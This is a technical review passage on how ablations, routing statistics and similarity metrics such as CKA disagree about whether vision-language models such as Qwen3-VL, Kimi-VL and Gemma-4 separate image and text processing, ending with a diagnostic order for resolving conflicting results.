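If removing a set of components lowers accuracy on image questions but not on text questions, the set may be specific to vision, or image questions may be more sensitive to the removal of any components. Ge and colleagues removed a random quarter of the experts in Qwen3-VL, and accuracy fell by 11.6 points on V\*, a test of small details in photographs, but by only 2.0 points on ARC-Easy, a text-only science test. Judging by these two tests alone, someone could mistake the random set for experts specific to vision.

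A double dissociation rules out this explanation. It requires two sets of components, A and B. Removing A harms vision and spares text, and removing B harms text and spares vision. If image questions were simply more fragile, removing B would harm them too. The statistic to test is an interaction, computed here from the costs in accuracy:

(vision cost of A − text cost of A) − (vision cost of B − text cost of B)

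A bootstrap over questions gives the uncertainty of the difference between two performance drops. That difference may be noise even when one drop is statistically significant and the other is not. Scores before the removal also have to be well away from the floor and ceiling of the scale, because performance cannot get worse on a task where the model already guesses, and real damage may not show up on a very easy task.

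Han and colleagues found a double dissociation between language and reasoning. Averaged over six models, removing language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by 0.5 points on reasoning tasks. Removing reasoning neurons lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on language tasks, but by 7.9 points (social reasoning) to 32.0 points (formal reasoning) on other tasks in the neurons' own domain. The separation was weaker for social reasoning, where the differences between domains were not significant. All inputs were text, so these results illustrate a double dissociation but are not evidence about modalities.

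### Removing experts from Qwen3-VL

Ge and colleagues ran the most detailed test of modality, using mixture-of-experts models. Their five main benchmarks have 120 questions each. POPE covers whether an object is present, MMVP uses pairs of images that CLIP confuses, V\* and ZoomBench cover small details, and TextVQA covers writing in a scene. Three harder benchmarks, with 100 to 120 questions each, use high-resolution and real-world images.

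They first removed all 727 vision-exclusive experts from Qwen3-VL, which image tokens use often and text tokens hardly at all. The router sent each token to its next-best experts instead. Accuracy on POPE stayed at 92.5%, V\* went from 83.3% to 84.2%, and MMVP fell from 80.0% to 77.5%. The average score fell by less than one point on the five main tests and on all eight. Setting the experts' output to zero gave much the same result.

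Removing random sets of experts of the same size lowered the score by 2.4 points, averaged over five sets and the main tests. This control matches the number of experts but not how much each modality uses them. Vision-exclusive experts receive 0.6% of text selections, while random sets drawn from the remaining experts would receive about 13%. The larger drop from removing random sets may therefore come from damage to text processing.

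A second comparison covers the 16 experts per layer that image tokens use most. Among these, the 344 vision-exclusive experts and the 424 dual-use experts receive similar shares of image selections. Removing the vision-exclusive experts lowered the score over the eight image tests by 0.7 points, while removing the dual-use experts lowered it by 31.5. An expert's share of image selections is therefore a poor predictor of how much image questions depend on it.

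The dual-use experts process the photograph, the question and the answer, so removing them everywhere doesn't show which of these roles matters. Ge and colleagues therefore used scoped ablation, which stops the router from selecting an expert only at chosen token positions. The image scope covers the image tokens, and the text scope covers the question, the generated answer and the markers around the image. The table gives changes in accuracy, except in the last column, which gives the increase in loss per token (in nats, units of natural logarithm) when the model predicts human-written captions.

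| Removed | Positions | Five main tests | All eight image tests | ARC-Easy (text only) | Caption loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 424 dual-use experts | All | −37.5 | −31.5 | −22.0 | +1.30 |
| 424 dual-use experts | Image | −1.7 | −1.0 | 0.0 | +0.04 |
| 424 dual-use experts | Text | −34.8 | −30.0 | −22.0 | +1.11 |
| Every routed expert, set to zero | Image | −3.0 | −3.6 | 0.0 | +0.14 |
| Every routed expert, set to zero | Text | −45.0 | −41.9 | −72.5 | +12.13 |

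Nearly all the damage from removing the dual-use experts occurs at text positions. These experts are not specific to vision, because ARC-Easy suffers too. (The zeros for ARC-Easy in the image rows are a check on the software, since that test has no image tokens.)

The 45-point drop in the last row is harder to interpret because the model almost stops working under this ablation. Accuracy on ARC-Easy falls from 98.5% to 26.0%, close to guessing among four options, and accuracy on POPE, which consists of yes-or-no questions, falls to 50.8%. The caption loss rises from 2.3 to 14.5 nats, which is worse than the roughly 11.9 nats from guessing evenly among the about 150,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. The drop therefore shows that the model cannot answer questions without experts at text positions, but not that vision in particular depends on them.

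The small effect of removing experts at image positions is more informative, since the model keeps working. Without experts, each image token still has the features from the image encoder, attention still updates it, and the question tokens can still attend to it. Qwen3-VL also receives extra encoder features in its first decoder layers, which may reduce the need for further processing.

Removing the experts at image positions mainly hurt the reading of text in images. Accuracy fell by 11.7 points on both TextVQA and MME-RealWorld-Lite, one of the harder tests, which also requires reading, but changed by less than 3 points on the other six tests. Averaging accuracy over many kinds of question can therefore hide the loss of an ability that depends on these experts.

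Ge and colleagues did not find a double dissociation between image and text experts. Removing the vision-exclusive experts did no clear harm to vision. When they removed the 213 text-exclusive experts and asked the model to choose which of four concepts a caption described, its log-odds for the right answer fell from 13.6 to 10.2. Accuracy stayed at 100% because the task was so easy.

These results come from a recent preprint, and the tests are small. If the ablation changes the correctness of 5% of answers, the 95% interval for the average over the 600 main questions is about ±1.8 points. The data therefore rule out a large loss of accuracy from removing the vision-exclusive experts, but not a loss of one or two points. Ge and colleagues also seem to have selected the experts using the same 600 questions. This probably matters little, because they selected on routing rather than on answers,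 and the harder tests gave similar results. Most of the tests require only one-word or multiple-choice answers, so the experts could matter more for long descriptions or multi-step reasoning. Removing vision-exclusive experts had equally little effect in Kimi-VL and Gemma-4, though Gemma-4 depends much more on its experts at image positions.

### When components can replace one another

An ablation can miss a component's role if another component can take over. If a model reads a street sign correctly as long as either expert A or expert B works, removing one of them has no effect, but removing both makes the model fail. Testing the experts one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

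Joint removal exposes this. On TextVQA, the test above was repeated with different numbers of experts removed at image positions. Re-routing away from the 16 experts per layer that image tokens use most raised accuracy by 3.3 points. Re-routing away from the top 32, which receive half of all image selections, raised it by 0.8. Removing every expert lowered it by 11.7. The model therefore needs the experts collectively for reading, although it can do without the busiest ones. The comparison is imperfect because the last ablation used zeros instead of re-routing.

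Ge and colleagues give the same explanation for why the vision-exclusive experts are dispensable, which is that different parts of the network can do the same job. They show that these experts are not idle. The experts' output is 0.175 times the length of their input, compared with 0.191 for the dual-use experts and 0.164 for all experts. They also receive more tokens from detailed parts of an image than from plain ones.

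But redundancy among experts can't be the whole explanation. On most of the tests, removing every expert at image positions lowered performance only slightly, so a substitute expert would have had little work to take over. The experts' changes to the image tokens seem mostly unnecessary for these tasks. Redundancy is a better fit for the reading results.

Removing experts in larger groups also tests for redundancy. The 727 least-used experts in Qwen3-VL are separate from the 727 vision-exclusive ones. Removing the least-used set lowered the average score on the eight image tests by about 0.5 points, removing the vision-exclusive set lowered it by about 0.1, and removing both lowered it by about 1.0. The least-used experts were therefore not an important backup for the vision-exclusive ones. Removing a single random set of 1,454 experts lowered the average by 3.4 points.

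In another experiment, Ge and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on text alone for 1,200 steps to test whether text would use the vision-exclusive experts more and, if so, whether vision accuracy would fall. With ordinary load balancing, these experts' share of text selections rose only from 2.7% to at most 4.5%. A stronger method, which adds a bias to each expert's routing score, raised it to 11.3%, close to the 11.8% expected if selections were spread evenly across all experts. Vision accuracy barely changed in either case, and text predictions became slightly worse under the stronger method. Each test had only 40 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by 2.5 points and the experiment could have missed a small loss.

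The stronger method also increased the share of image selections that went to these experts from 27% to 59%, so text did not displace images. The experiment shows that a large change in routing can leave behaviour almost unchanged, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when vision loses its experts.

### Training selected experts instead of removing them

Choosing the right experts helps when adapting a model, even though experts can be removed with little loss in performance. Marsili and colleagues selected experts in Qwen3-VL by subject. They multiplied each expert's router weights by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and kept an expert if at least nine of its ten highest-scoring tokens related to the subject. This selected 2,768 experts for mathematics, 1,103 for medicine and 1,290 for remote sensing, with little overlap.

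They trained the selected experts together with the router, the attention projections and the output layer, on one subject after another. The table gives accuracy after each stage. LoRA is a common method that adds a small number of trainable weights.

| Method | Mathematics | Medicine | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected experts | 64.6% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| All parameters | 63.8% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
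| Random experts, same number | 60.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| LoRA | 55.8% | 52.0% | 49.4% |

Selective training updated 21.7% to 47.0% of the parameters and ran four times as fast as training all of them. But much of the improvement depends on the shared parts of the decoder. In a separate comparison, training only the selected experts gave 52.2% in mathematics, and training the router as well raised this to 63.4%.

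These results don't contradict the ablations. Ge and colleagues argue that ablation results, not routing, should determine which experts to fine-tune, and they cite Marsili and colleagues' method as one that relies on routing. But that method selects experts by subject rather than modality, and it uses the router's weights without recording any routing. Ablation also tests whether the current model needs an expert, while adaptation tests whether changing that expert helps the model learn. An expert that has a working substitute may still be a good place to store something new.

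The advantage of selecting particular experts is also less certain than it appears from the table. As another control, Marsili and colleagues drew random experts only from those they had not selected. This set matched the selected experts in mathematics but did worse in the other two subjects. It also did better in mathematics than random experts from the full pool, even though that pool included the selected experts. Either the random draws vary a lot, or many different sets of experts can learn mathematics equally well. Removing the selected mathematics experts before and after adaptation would show whether training had made the model depend on them.

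### Four neurons that stop a whole model

A much smaller ablation can have a far larger effect. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ranked neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B by the size of their activations on 3,000 photographs. They then masked the highest-ranked ones in order and tested the model on new photographs.

Damage was measured by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text poorly, and by CLIP score, which measures how well a description matches its image. Masking four outputs of the language model's feed-forward blocks raised perplexity from between 2 and 3 to more than 10,000 for all ten object categories tested. The model stopped producing meaningful text, with or without an image in the input. Masking the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

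Masking the four neurons also harms answers to image questions, so they are not "text neurons" in the sense of a double dissociation. When Lu and colleagues masked neurons in the vision components instead, the descriptions no longer matched the images, but perplexity rose at most about fivefold. This required masking 17% to 30% of the neurons in the image encoder or 61% to 97% of those in the adapter. Removing nearly the whole adapter would presumably cut off the image whichever neurons were chosen. LLaVA also doesn't use its image encoder for text-only questions, so damage there can't affect them.

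The collapse may be better evidence of abnormal values than of where the model stores its language ability. Two of the four neurons are in the second layer and two in the second-to-last, and each feeds a single coordinate of the hidden state. The extreme values of sink tokens in this model also lie in two fixed coordinates. The first pair of neurons may create these values and the second pair may remove them before the output. Checking whether the neurons feed those same two coordinates would settle this.

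If that explanation is right, masking either pair would change the scale of the hidden states that later computations receive. Random neurons would then be a poor control, because setting a small activation to zero disturbs the network much less. A better test would replace the four activations with their averages, computed separately for sink tokens and ordinary tokens. If the model still worked normally, it would need the activations to be large but would not need them to carry information about the input. InstructBLIP, a similar model, collapsed only after at least 1,000 neurons were masked, so such models do not all depend so heavily on four neurons.

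### Do images and text use different neurons and circuits?

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, looked for neurons involved in recalling the same fact from different inputs. One kind of question named a person or object in text, without an image. Another included an image but replaced the name with a phrase such as "the person in the image". A third included both the image and the name. For each kind, they ranked the neurons by how much their activation at the last token raised the score of the relevant word.

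In InstructBLIP, the top 1,000 neurons for text-only questions and for image questions had an overlap of 0.022, on a scale where identical sets score 1. In Qwen-VL, the overlap was about 0.3. But in InstructBLIP, the top neurons for the third kind of question, which has both an image and a name, had an overlap of 0.93 with those for image questions and almost none with those for text-only questions. The neurons therefore seem to depend on whether an image is present, rather than on which modality identifies the subject. Adding a blank or unrelated image to the text-only question would test this.

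Fu and colleagues conclude that knowledge lies in separate pathways for each modality, and that this is why changing a fact for image questions can leave the answer to text questions unchanged. The results of their own editing experiments are more mixed. The table shows how often the model gave the new fact after they edited only one group of neurons.

| Model | Edited neurons | Text-only questions | Questions with an image |
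|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Found with text-only questions | 88.7% | 60.7% |
| InstructBLIP | Found with image questions | 86.7% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Found with text-only questions | 65.9% | 25.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Found with image questions | 63.9% | 88.5% |

Editing the image group changed text-only answers almost as often as editing the text group did. The edit adds a learned offset to a neuron's output weights, which has no effect if the neuron is inactive, so neurons in the image group must also be active for text-only questions, even though they don't rank at the top. The edits also considerably changed the model's answers about unrelated facts. Successfully writing a new fact into a set of neurons doesn't show that the old fact was there. Removing each group and testing both kinds of question would test dependence more directly.

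Circuit studies extend this approach from individual neurons to the connected components that a task uses. According to Ge and colleagues, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin et al., 2025) found that dense models use largely separate circuits for the vision and text versions of the same task. This is compatible with the small role of vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL, since two circuits can pass through the same experts but use different attention heads or neurons.

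A low overlap between circuits is hard to interpret without a reference value. In the text-only models of Han and colleagues, tasks within the same domain shared only 12.9% of their top neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. A 10% overlap between vision and text could therefore be close to the overlap between two related text tasks. The overlap also depends on the cutoff, and rose from 3.0% to 10.2% between domains when Han and colleagues selected the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%. The best reference is the overlap between circuits found from two halves of the same task's data. To test whether the circuits are functionally separate, a researcher can remove the vision circuit and run the text version of the task, then do the reverse.

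### Blocking attention between image and text

In a decoder, image tokens influence the answer only if later tokens attend to them, directly or through intermediate tokens. Attention knockout tests these connections by setting chosen attention weights to zero in every head of the selected layers. The tokens and all other connections stay in place, so the method tests one information path at a time.

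*The Narrow Gate*, a 2024 study since updated, applies this method to six models. Chameleon and Emu3 were trained from scratch on images and text together and can generate both. The other four, including LLaVA, build on pretrained language models. In every model, a special end-of-image token follows the image.

In Chameleon and Emu3, blocking attention to this one token harmed image captioning more than blocking attention to all the image tokens did. In the other models, visual information reached the text through many image tokens. Since image and text tokens stay far apart in Chameleon and Emu3, strong geometric separation doesn't prevent information from passing between modalities.

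Chameleon may still need its image tokens despite this result. The end-of-image token comes after them and can collect their information through its own attention, so the text tokens can still get that information indirectly when their direct connections to the image tokens are blocked. As with redundant experts, blocking one route has little effect if another remains. Blocking the connections between the image tokens and the end-of-image token would show how much of the information takes the indirect route.

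Attention weights alone would have misidentified which token in Chameleon represents what an image shows. Neighbour overlap with image categories measures how often inputs with similar hidden states at a given token show the same kind of object. In the middle and final layers, the last image token receives 66% to 86% of the attention from text to the image part of the input, but its overlap is near zero. The end-of-image token receives only roughly 15% to 20% of that attention, yet its overlap exceeds 0.4.

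The last image token would therefore be a useful control. Blocking a heavily attended token can disturb a model even if it has no relevant content. Removing the token before normalising the attention weights increases the weights on the other tokens, while setting its weight to zero afterwards brings the total below one and usually shrinks the attention output. Either change can give later layers unusual inputs. If blocking the last image token did little harm and blocking the end-of-image token did a lot, it would be hard to attribute the difference to lost attention alone.

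Replacing the token's hidden state provides further evidence. The study takes the state from a run on a different image and inserts it into the current run, then measures how closely the new output matches the output for that other image. The measure is

similarity = Σ min(qᵢ, pᵢ)

where qᵢ is the probability of word i after the replacement and pᵢ is its probability for the other image. Damage alone would lower the quality of the answer but would have no reason to move it towards that particular image. In Chameleon and Emu3, editing the end-of-image token changed what the generated text described, so the token transmits visual content and is not merely necessary for the model to run. The study also proposes a fine-tuning method that spreads this transfer over many image tokens, which would make the reliance on a single token a product of training rather than a fixed property of the architecture.

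## Finding out why metrics disagree about one model

Chameleon keeps its image and text tokens far apart but still passes visual content from one to the other, so a distance metric and an intervention can seem to contradict each other. Both results are correct because they concern different properties. The table shows which properties affect each metric. For metrics that compare vectors, it assumes one vector per input.

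| Metric | Position of one modality | Rotation of one modality | Which caption belongs to which photograph | Ratio of image to text tokens | Spare components that can take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | Yes | Only if the centroid moves | No | No | No |
| RMG | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Linear separability | Yes | Usually | No | Yes, unless both classes have equal weight | No |
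| CKA | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Procrustes distance, without centring | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Routing mutual information | No | No | No | Yes, unless both modalities have equal weight | No |
| Ablation | No | No | No | No | Yes, they can hide a component's role |

Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between paired vectors after rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible. A "no" in the token ratio column is an advantage, but in any other column it means the metric doesn't detect that change. Klabunde and colleagues list such invariances for more than thirty measures.

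Some disagreements follow from the mathematics alone. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if linear CKA is close to 1, a linear regression can predict one set of vectors well from the other. But good linear prediction doesn't guarantee a high CKA. Suppose photograph vectors have a variance of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, caption vectors have the opposite variances, and the two modalities are perfectly correlated along each direction. A linear map then predicts every caption vector exactly, but CKA is only 20/101, or about 0.20, because the direction in which each modality varies most is the one in which the other varies least.

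Two networks can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations. But Klabunde and colleagues point out that if their outputs differ, their representations must differ in some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the difference. The same applies to a decoder's representations of a written question and its spoken version when it answers only the written one correctly, even if CKA is high in the middle layers.

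### Two small networks with opposite results

Two constructed networks, whose every detail is known, show how far the metrics can diverge. In both, each input contains two numbers, a and b, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is their product. The output layer reads the answer from r, one coordinate of the hidden state, and guesses if r is 0. Each photograph has the same answer as its caption.

The network with identical experts has one token per input. Its hidden state contains a, b, r = 0 and a small modality marker, which is 0.01 for images and −0.01 for text. The router uses the marker's sign to send images to expert A and text to expert B. Both experts have the same weights, and each writes the product of a and b into r.

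The network with a shared expert has two tokens per input and no marker. In both modalities, the router sends the first token to expert D, which adds nothing, and the second to expert C, which multiplies a by b and adds the result to r. Images have a and b on the second token, with r = 0. Captions already have the answer in r, and their a and b are 0. The table gives the results after the layer for a large, balanced set of inputs. This network's vectors are taken from the second token.

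| Measurement | Identical experts | Shared expert |
|---|---|---|
| Routing mutual information | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Centroid distance | 0.02 | 0 |
| Best possible linear separability | 100% | 75% |
| CKA | 1 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy after re-routing away from A or C | Images 100%, text 100% | Images 50%, text 100% |
| Accuracy after zeroing A or C | Images 50%, text 100% | Images 50%, text 100% |

With identical experts, routing separates the modalities completely, but the layer has the same effect as a single dense block, so the gap stays at 0.02. Re-routing images to expert B doesn't hurt performance because B does the same calculation. Zeroing A leaves r at 0, so the model performs at chance.

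Zeroing B would harm text and spare images, so the two zero ablations together give a perfect double dissociation between experts with identical weights. The ablations show that each modality depends on its own route, but not that the routes perform different computations. Running both experts on the same tokens and comparing their outputs would show that they are interchangeable.

This network also shows why routing information can be high when the centroid distance is tiny. A router chooses experts using only the token's hidden state, so its choice can't contain more information about modality than the hidden state does, but a difference of 0.02 is enough for it to send the modalities to different experts. If routing information is high but a good classifier can't predict modality from the router's input, the two measurements probably come from different layers or tokens.

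With a shared expert, routing and centroid distance show no separation, although only the image questions depend on the expert. Without C, the model would also fail a written puzzle that supplied a and b separately, so C is not a vision expert in any strong sense. An image-only deficit can therefore reflect a step that the image questions happen to require. The right control is a text task with the same step.

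### Load balancing can create vision-exclusive experts

In real models, routing also depends on load balancing, which stops a router from sending most tokens to a few experts. Kimi-VL adds a learned bias to each expert's routing score. The bias is the same for image and text tokens but can still separate them. Suppose the router gives expert 1 a score of 0.50 and expert 2 a score of 0.48 for image tokens, and scores of 0.60 and 0.20 for text tokens. Every token goes to expert 1. Adding 0.05 to expert 2's score moves all the image tokens to expert 2 but no text tokens, so expert 2 becomes vision-exclusive although neither expert has changed.

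Ge and colleagues set these biases to zero in the trained Kimi-VL. The number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, of which 40 were among the original 144. Accuracy changed by at most 5 points on any test, which is within the noise for 120 questions. Removing the vision-exclusive experts also lowered accuracy by at most 5 points on any test, with or without the biases. The same weights can therefore have nearly three times as many vision-exclusive experts under one routing rule as under another, without a clear change in behaviour.

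The number of exclusive experts may have fallen partly because the definition requires a minimum level of use. Without the bias, image selections concentrate on fewer experts, so fewer can reach that minimum. Comparing routing mutual information with and without the bias would show whether routing also became less dependent on modality. The experiment doesn't show how many exclusive experts would form in a model trained without balancing, because Kimi-VL's router was trained with the bias.

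The text-only training of Qwen3-VL helps separate the effect of balancing from that of the training data. With no balancing loss, the share of text selections going to the vision-exclusive experts still rose slightly, from 2.7% to 3.1%. A balancing loss with a coefficient of 0.01 raised it to 3.6%. The share was also 3.6% when these experts were frozen during training, so the change came from the router rather than from experts adapting to text. The loss on unseen text stayed between 0.874 and 0.876 nats at every strength of the balancing loss, so using the extra experts didn't help the model predict text.

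Balancing with a bias, as in Kimi-VL, had a much larger effect. Because the bias applies to every token, image tokens moved too, even though the training data contained none. The group's preference for images over text fell from 10:1 to about 5:1, with little effect on vision accuracy.

Ge and colleagues then trained each model on image captions for 400 steps. On each of four 40-question vision tests, all but one model scored within two questions of a control that had no text-only training. The exception, which kept its bias during caption training, scored three questions below the control on TextVQA.

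Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Relax Within, Balance Across*, provide independent evidence by changing the balancing loss itself. They split each feed-forward block of a dense 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL into four experts, with two chosen per token, and fine-tuned the result. The standard loss pools all tokens and penalises uneven total load, which leaves room for opposite preferences:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
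|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image selections | 30% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Text selections | 5% | 45% | 25% | 25% |
| Total, with 80% image tokens | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The total is perfectly even here, although images use expert 1 six times as often as text does. When images supply most of the tokens, only a much larger opposite imbalance among text tokens can offset a small imbalance among image tokens.

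The trained model showed this pattern. Its image and text loads had a correlation of −0.95, and the sum of the absolute differences between them was 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 2. Balancing images and text separately reduced the difference to 0.14. This drop shows only that the new loss worked, since the loss pushes both modalities towards uniform use. But average accuracy on six benchmarks hardly changed (65.8% and 66.1%), so the model could do without most of the routing difference.

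Opposite use of experts for images and text explains less of the disagreement between metrics in released models. Wu and colleagues also measured the Qwen3-VL model that Ge and colleagues studied, along with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In each layer, they computed the cosine between the image load's deviation from uniform use and the text load's. Perfect opposition would give −1, but the median was −0.08 in Qwen3-VL and 0.11 in Qwen3.5. These models tend to use different experts for images and text, but the two patterns of use are mostly unrelated.

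Load balancing is therefore a confound when researchers use routing statistics as evidence of how a model divides its work. Comparisons between models should state each model's balancing method and its strength. If a model has a routing bias, researchers can easily measure routing with and without it.

### Similar routing but different dependence

Without its bias, Kimi-VL has the same proportion of vision-exclusive experts as Gemma-4, and Ge and colleagues describe its image routing as equally narrow. But setting the output of every routed expert to zero at image positions changes the two models' accuracy by very different amounts. The last two columns give this change in points, first over the five main tests and then without TextVQA.

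| Model | Effective experts for image tokens | Image selections on the busiest eighth of experts | Vision-exclusive | All five tests | Without TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 96 of 128 | 34% | 11.8% | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| Kimi-VL | 55 of 64 | 27% | 8.7% | −2.0 | +1.7 |
| Kimi-VL, no bias | 31 of 64 | 54% | 3.2% | −3.8 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-4 | 35 of 128 | 73% | 3.2% | −25.5 | −18.1 |

Kimi-VL loses accuracy only on reading text in images, whereas Gemma-4 also loses accuracy on the other tests. Silencing the experts at text positions lowers both models' scores by about 37 points, so Gemma-4 isn't simply more fragile overall.

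Kimi-VL without its bias and Gemma-4 use similar numbers of effective experts, 31 and 35, but these are 48% and 27% of a layer, so Gemma-4's routing is narrower in relative terms. The busiest eighth of the experts receives 54% of image selections in Kimi-VL and 73% in Gemma-4. Narrower routing alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because removing the bias from Kimi-VL doubled the concentration but increased the damage from silencing by only 1.8 points.

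Ge and colleagues leave the difference unexplained. It may come from the number of image tokens, which is at most 280 in Gemma-4 and 1,024 in Kimi-VL. Each token in Gemma-4 may have to represent more of the picture and so need more processing. Repeating the ablation in Kimi-VL at a lower resolution would test this. Another possibility is that zero is a more abnormal value for the expert output in Gemma-4 than in Kimi-VL. Replacing the output with its average over image tokens would show how much of the 25.5 points comes from the missing information.

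### A diagnostic order

A researcher with conflicting results should begin with the checks that require no new experiments, starting with which layers and token positions each study measured. Routing in Qwen3.5 depends strongly on input type in the early layers and much less in the middle ones, so two studies of different layers could reach opposite conclusions. The scoped ablations of Qwen3-VL's dual-use experts show that token positions matter just as much.

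Taking the best score over all layers causes a less obvious mismatch. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four studies that drew conflicting conclusions about the same vision and language models. One source of conflict was the calibration by Gröger and colleagues, which compares the highest observed CKA with the highest CKA after shuffling. Suppose a middle layer scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and a late layer scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.45. The middle layer alone has a calibrated score of (0.50 − 0.10)/0.90, or 0.44. Taking the maximum over both layers pairs the middle layer's score with the late layer's chance level, which lowers the calibrated score to (0.50 − 0.45)/0.55, or 0.09.

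Among the original LLaMA models, this kind of calibration changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the comparison at the middle or last layer, the calibrated trend kept its sign. The disappearance of the CKA trend therefore isn't firm evidence against global convergence.

The next step is to match the metrics' inputs and weighting. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) measured how well speech representations reproduce the acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. Pretrained models scored 0.0545 higher than simple spectral features. Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved this difference by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of vowels moved it by only 0.005. Metrics therefore need to be compared on the same examples, not just on the same number of examples. For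 routing, the researcher also has to give images and text equal weight before comparing values.

The third check is to express each value relative to its chance level and a realistic maximum. Khaous and Wisniewski used untrained networks as the lower reference and a perfect match as the upper one. The interval between them was 0.50 for representational similarity analysis, but 0.33 and 0.17 for the two other measures they tested. A difference of 0.1 would cover 20% of the widest interval and 57% of the narrowest. Comparing raw scores could therefore make similar effects look large on one metric and small on another.

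If the conflict remains, the table of blind spots suggests which property to change. For instance, if centroid distance and CKA are both high, a constant shift may separate the modalities, as in the four-point example. A nearest-neighbour test on the centred vectors then shows whether the distributions still differ, as they do in CLIP.

Agreement between metrics needs a similar check, because two metrics may use nearly the same information. One of the four studies examined by Shi and colleagues compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all examples with the smallest total edge length. About 88% of the edges shared by a vision model's tree and a language model's tree joined an example to its nearest neighbour. This metric's agreement with nearest-neighbour overlap therefore adds little independent support.

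Ablation method and redundancy come last because checking them requires new runs. Even in text-only models, how much an expert is used is a poor guide to its importance. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four statistics, such as how often the router picks an expert, in three of these models. At each of 200 token positions per layer, they zeroed the active expert that scored highest on a statistic and then the one that scored lowest. None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would raise the loss more. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) also found that routing statistics can differ greatly from the loss caused by removing an expert.

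Engmann and colleagues also show why a harmless ablation may reveal little about the expert removed. In OLMoE, one of the three models, removing seven of a token's eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats in the early and middle layers tested, so almost any expert in those layers would look unnecessary. In the last layer, removing two raised the loss by 0.155 nats. Researchers should therefore confirm that removing a large part of a layer does harm before they interpret the harmless removal of a small part.

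Removing one expert at a time is especially likely to miss an expert's role. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed single experts associated with concepts such as religion and clock times, using 64 prompts per concept. This caused no reliable concept-specific drop compared with removing a matched control expert. The model may have compensated for the missing expert. For clock times, the model also gave the relevant words a probability of 99.98% before the removal, so a slight impairment might not have shown.

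The table lists common patterns after these checks, with the explanations that remain and a test that would help to distinguish them.

| Pattern | Possible readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High centroid distance, high CKA | A shift separates two similar arrangements, or a few dominant directions or outliers inflate CKA | Remove outliers and the top direction from each modality, then recompute debiased CKA |
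| Small centroid distance, near-perfect linear separability | The modalities differ along a direction with little variance, and the model may or may not use it | Remove that direction and count changed answers |
| Small centroid distance, low CKA | The modalities arrange content differently, or the pairs match poorly | Compare two captions of the same photograph as a reference |
| Good linear prediction between modalities, low CKA | The modalities share content but give it different variance, or the regression has overfitted | Test the prediction on new pairs, then equalise the variances and recompute CKA |
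| High CKA, different answers to paired inputs | The modalities differ in position or orientation, or diverge in later layers | Measure centroid distance and principal angles in every layer |
| High routing information, no cost from re-routing | Other experts do the same work, or the task doesn't need that work | Zero the same experts at the same positions |
| High routing information, a cost from zeroing but not from re-routing | The experts are interchangeable, or zero is an abnormal value | Replace their output with its average, and run the substitute experts on the same tokens |
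| Routing information near zero, an image-only deficit after ablation | Image questions need a step that the text questions don't, image questions are more fragile, or combinations of experts depend on modality | Add a text task with the same step and a size-matched random control, and predict modality from complete sets of experts |
| Similar routing in two models, different ablation costs | The models differ in image tokens, balancing or sensitivity to the replacement value | Match the number of image tokens and use average outputs in both models |
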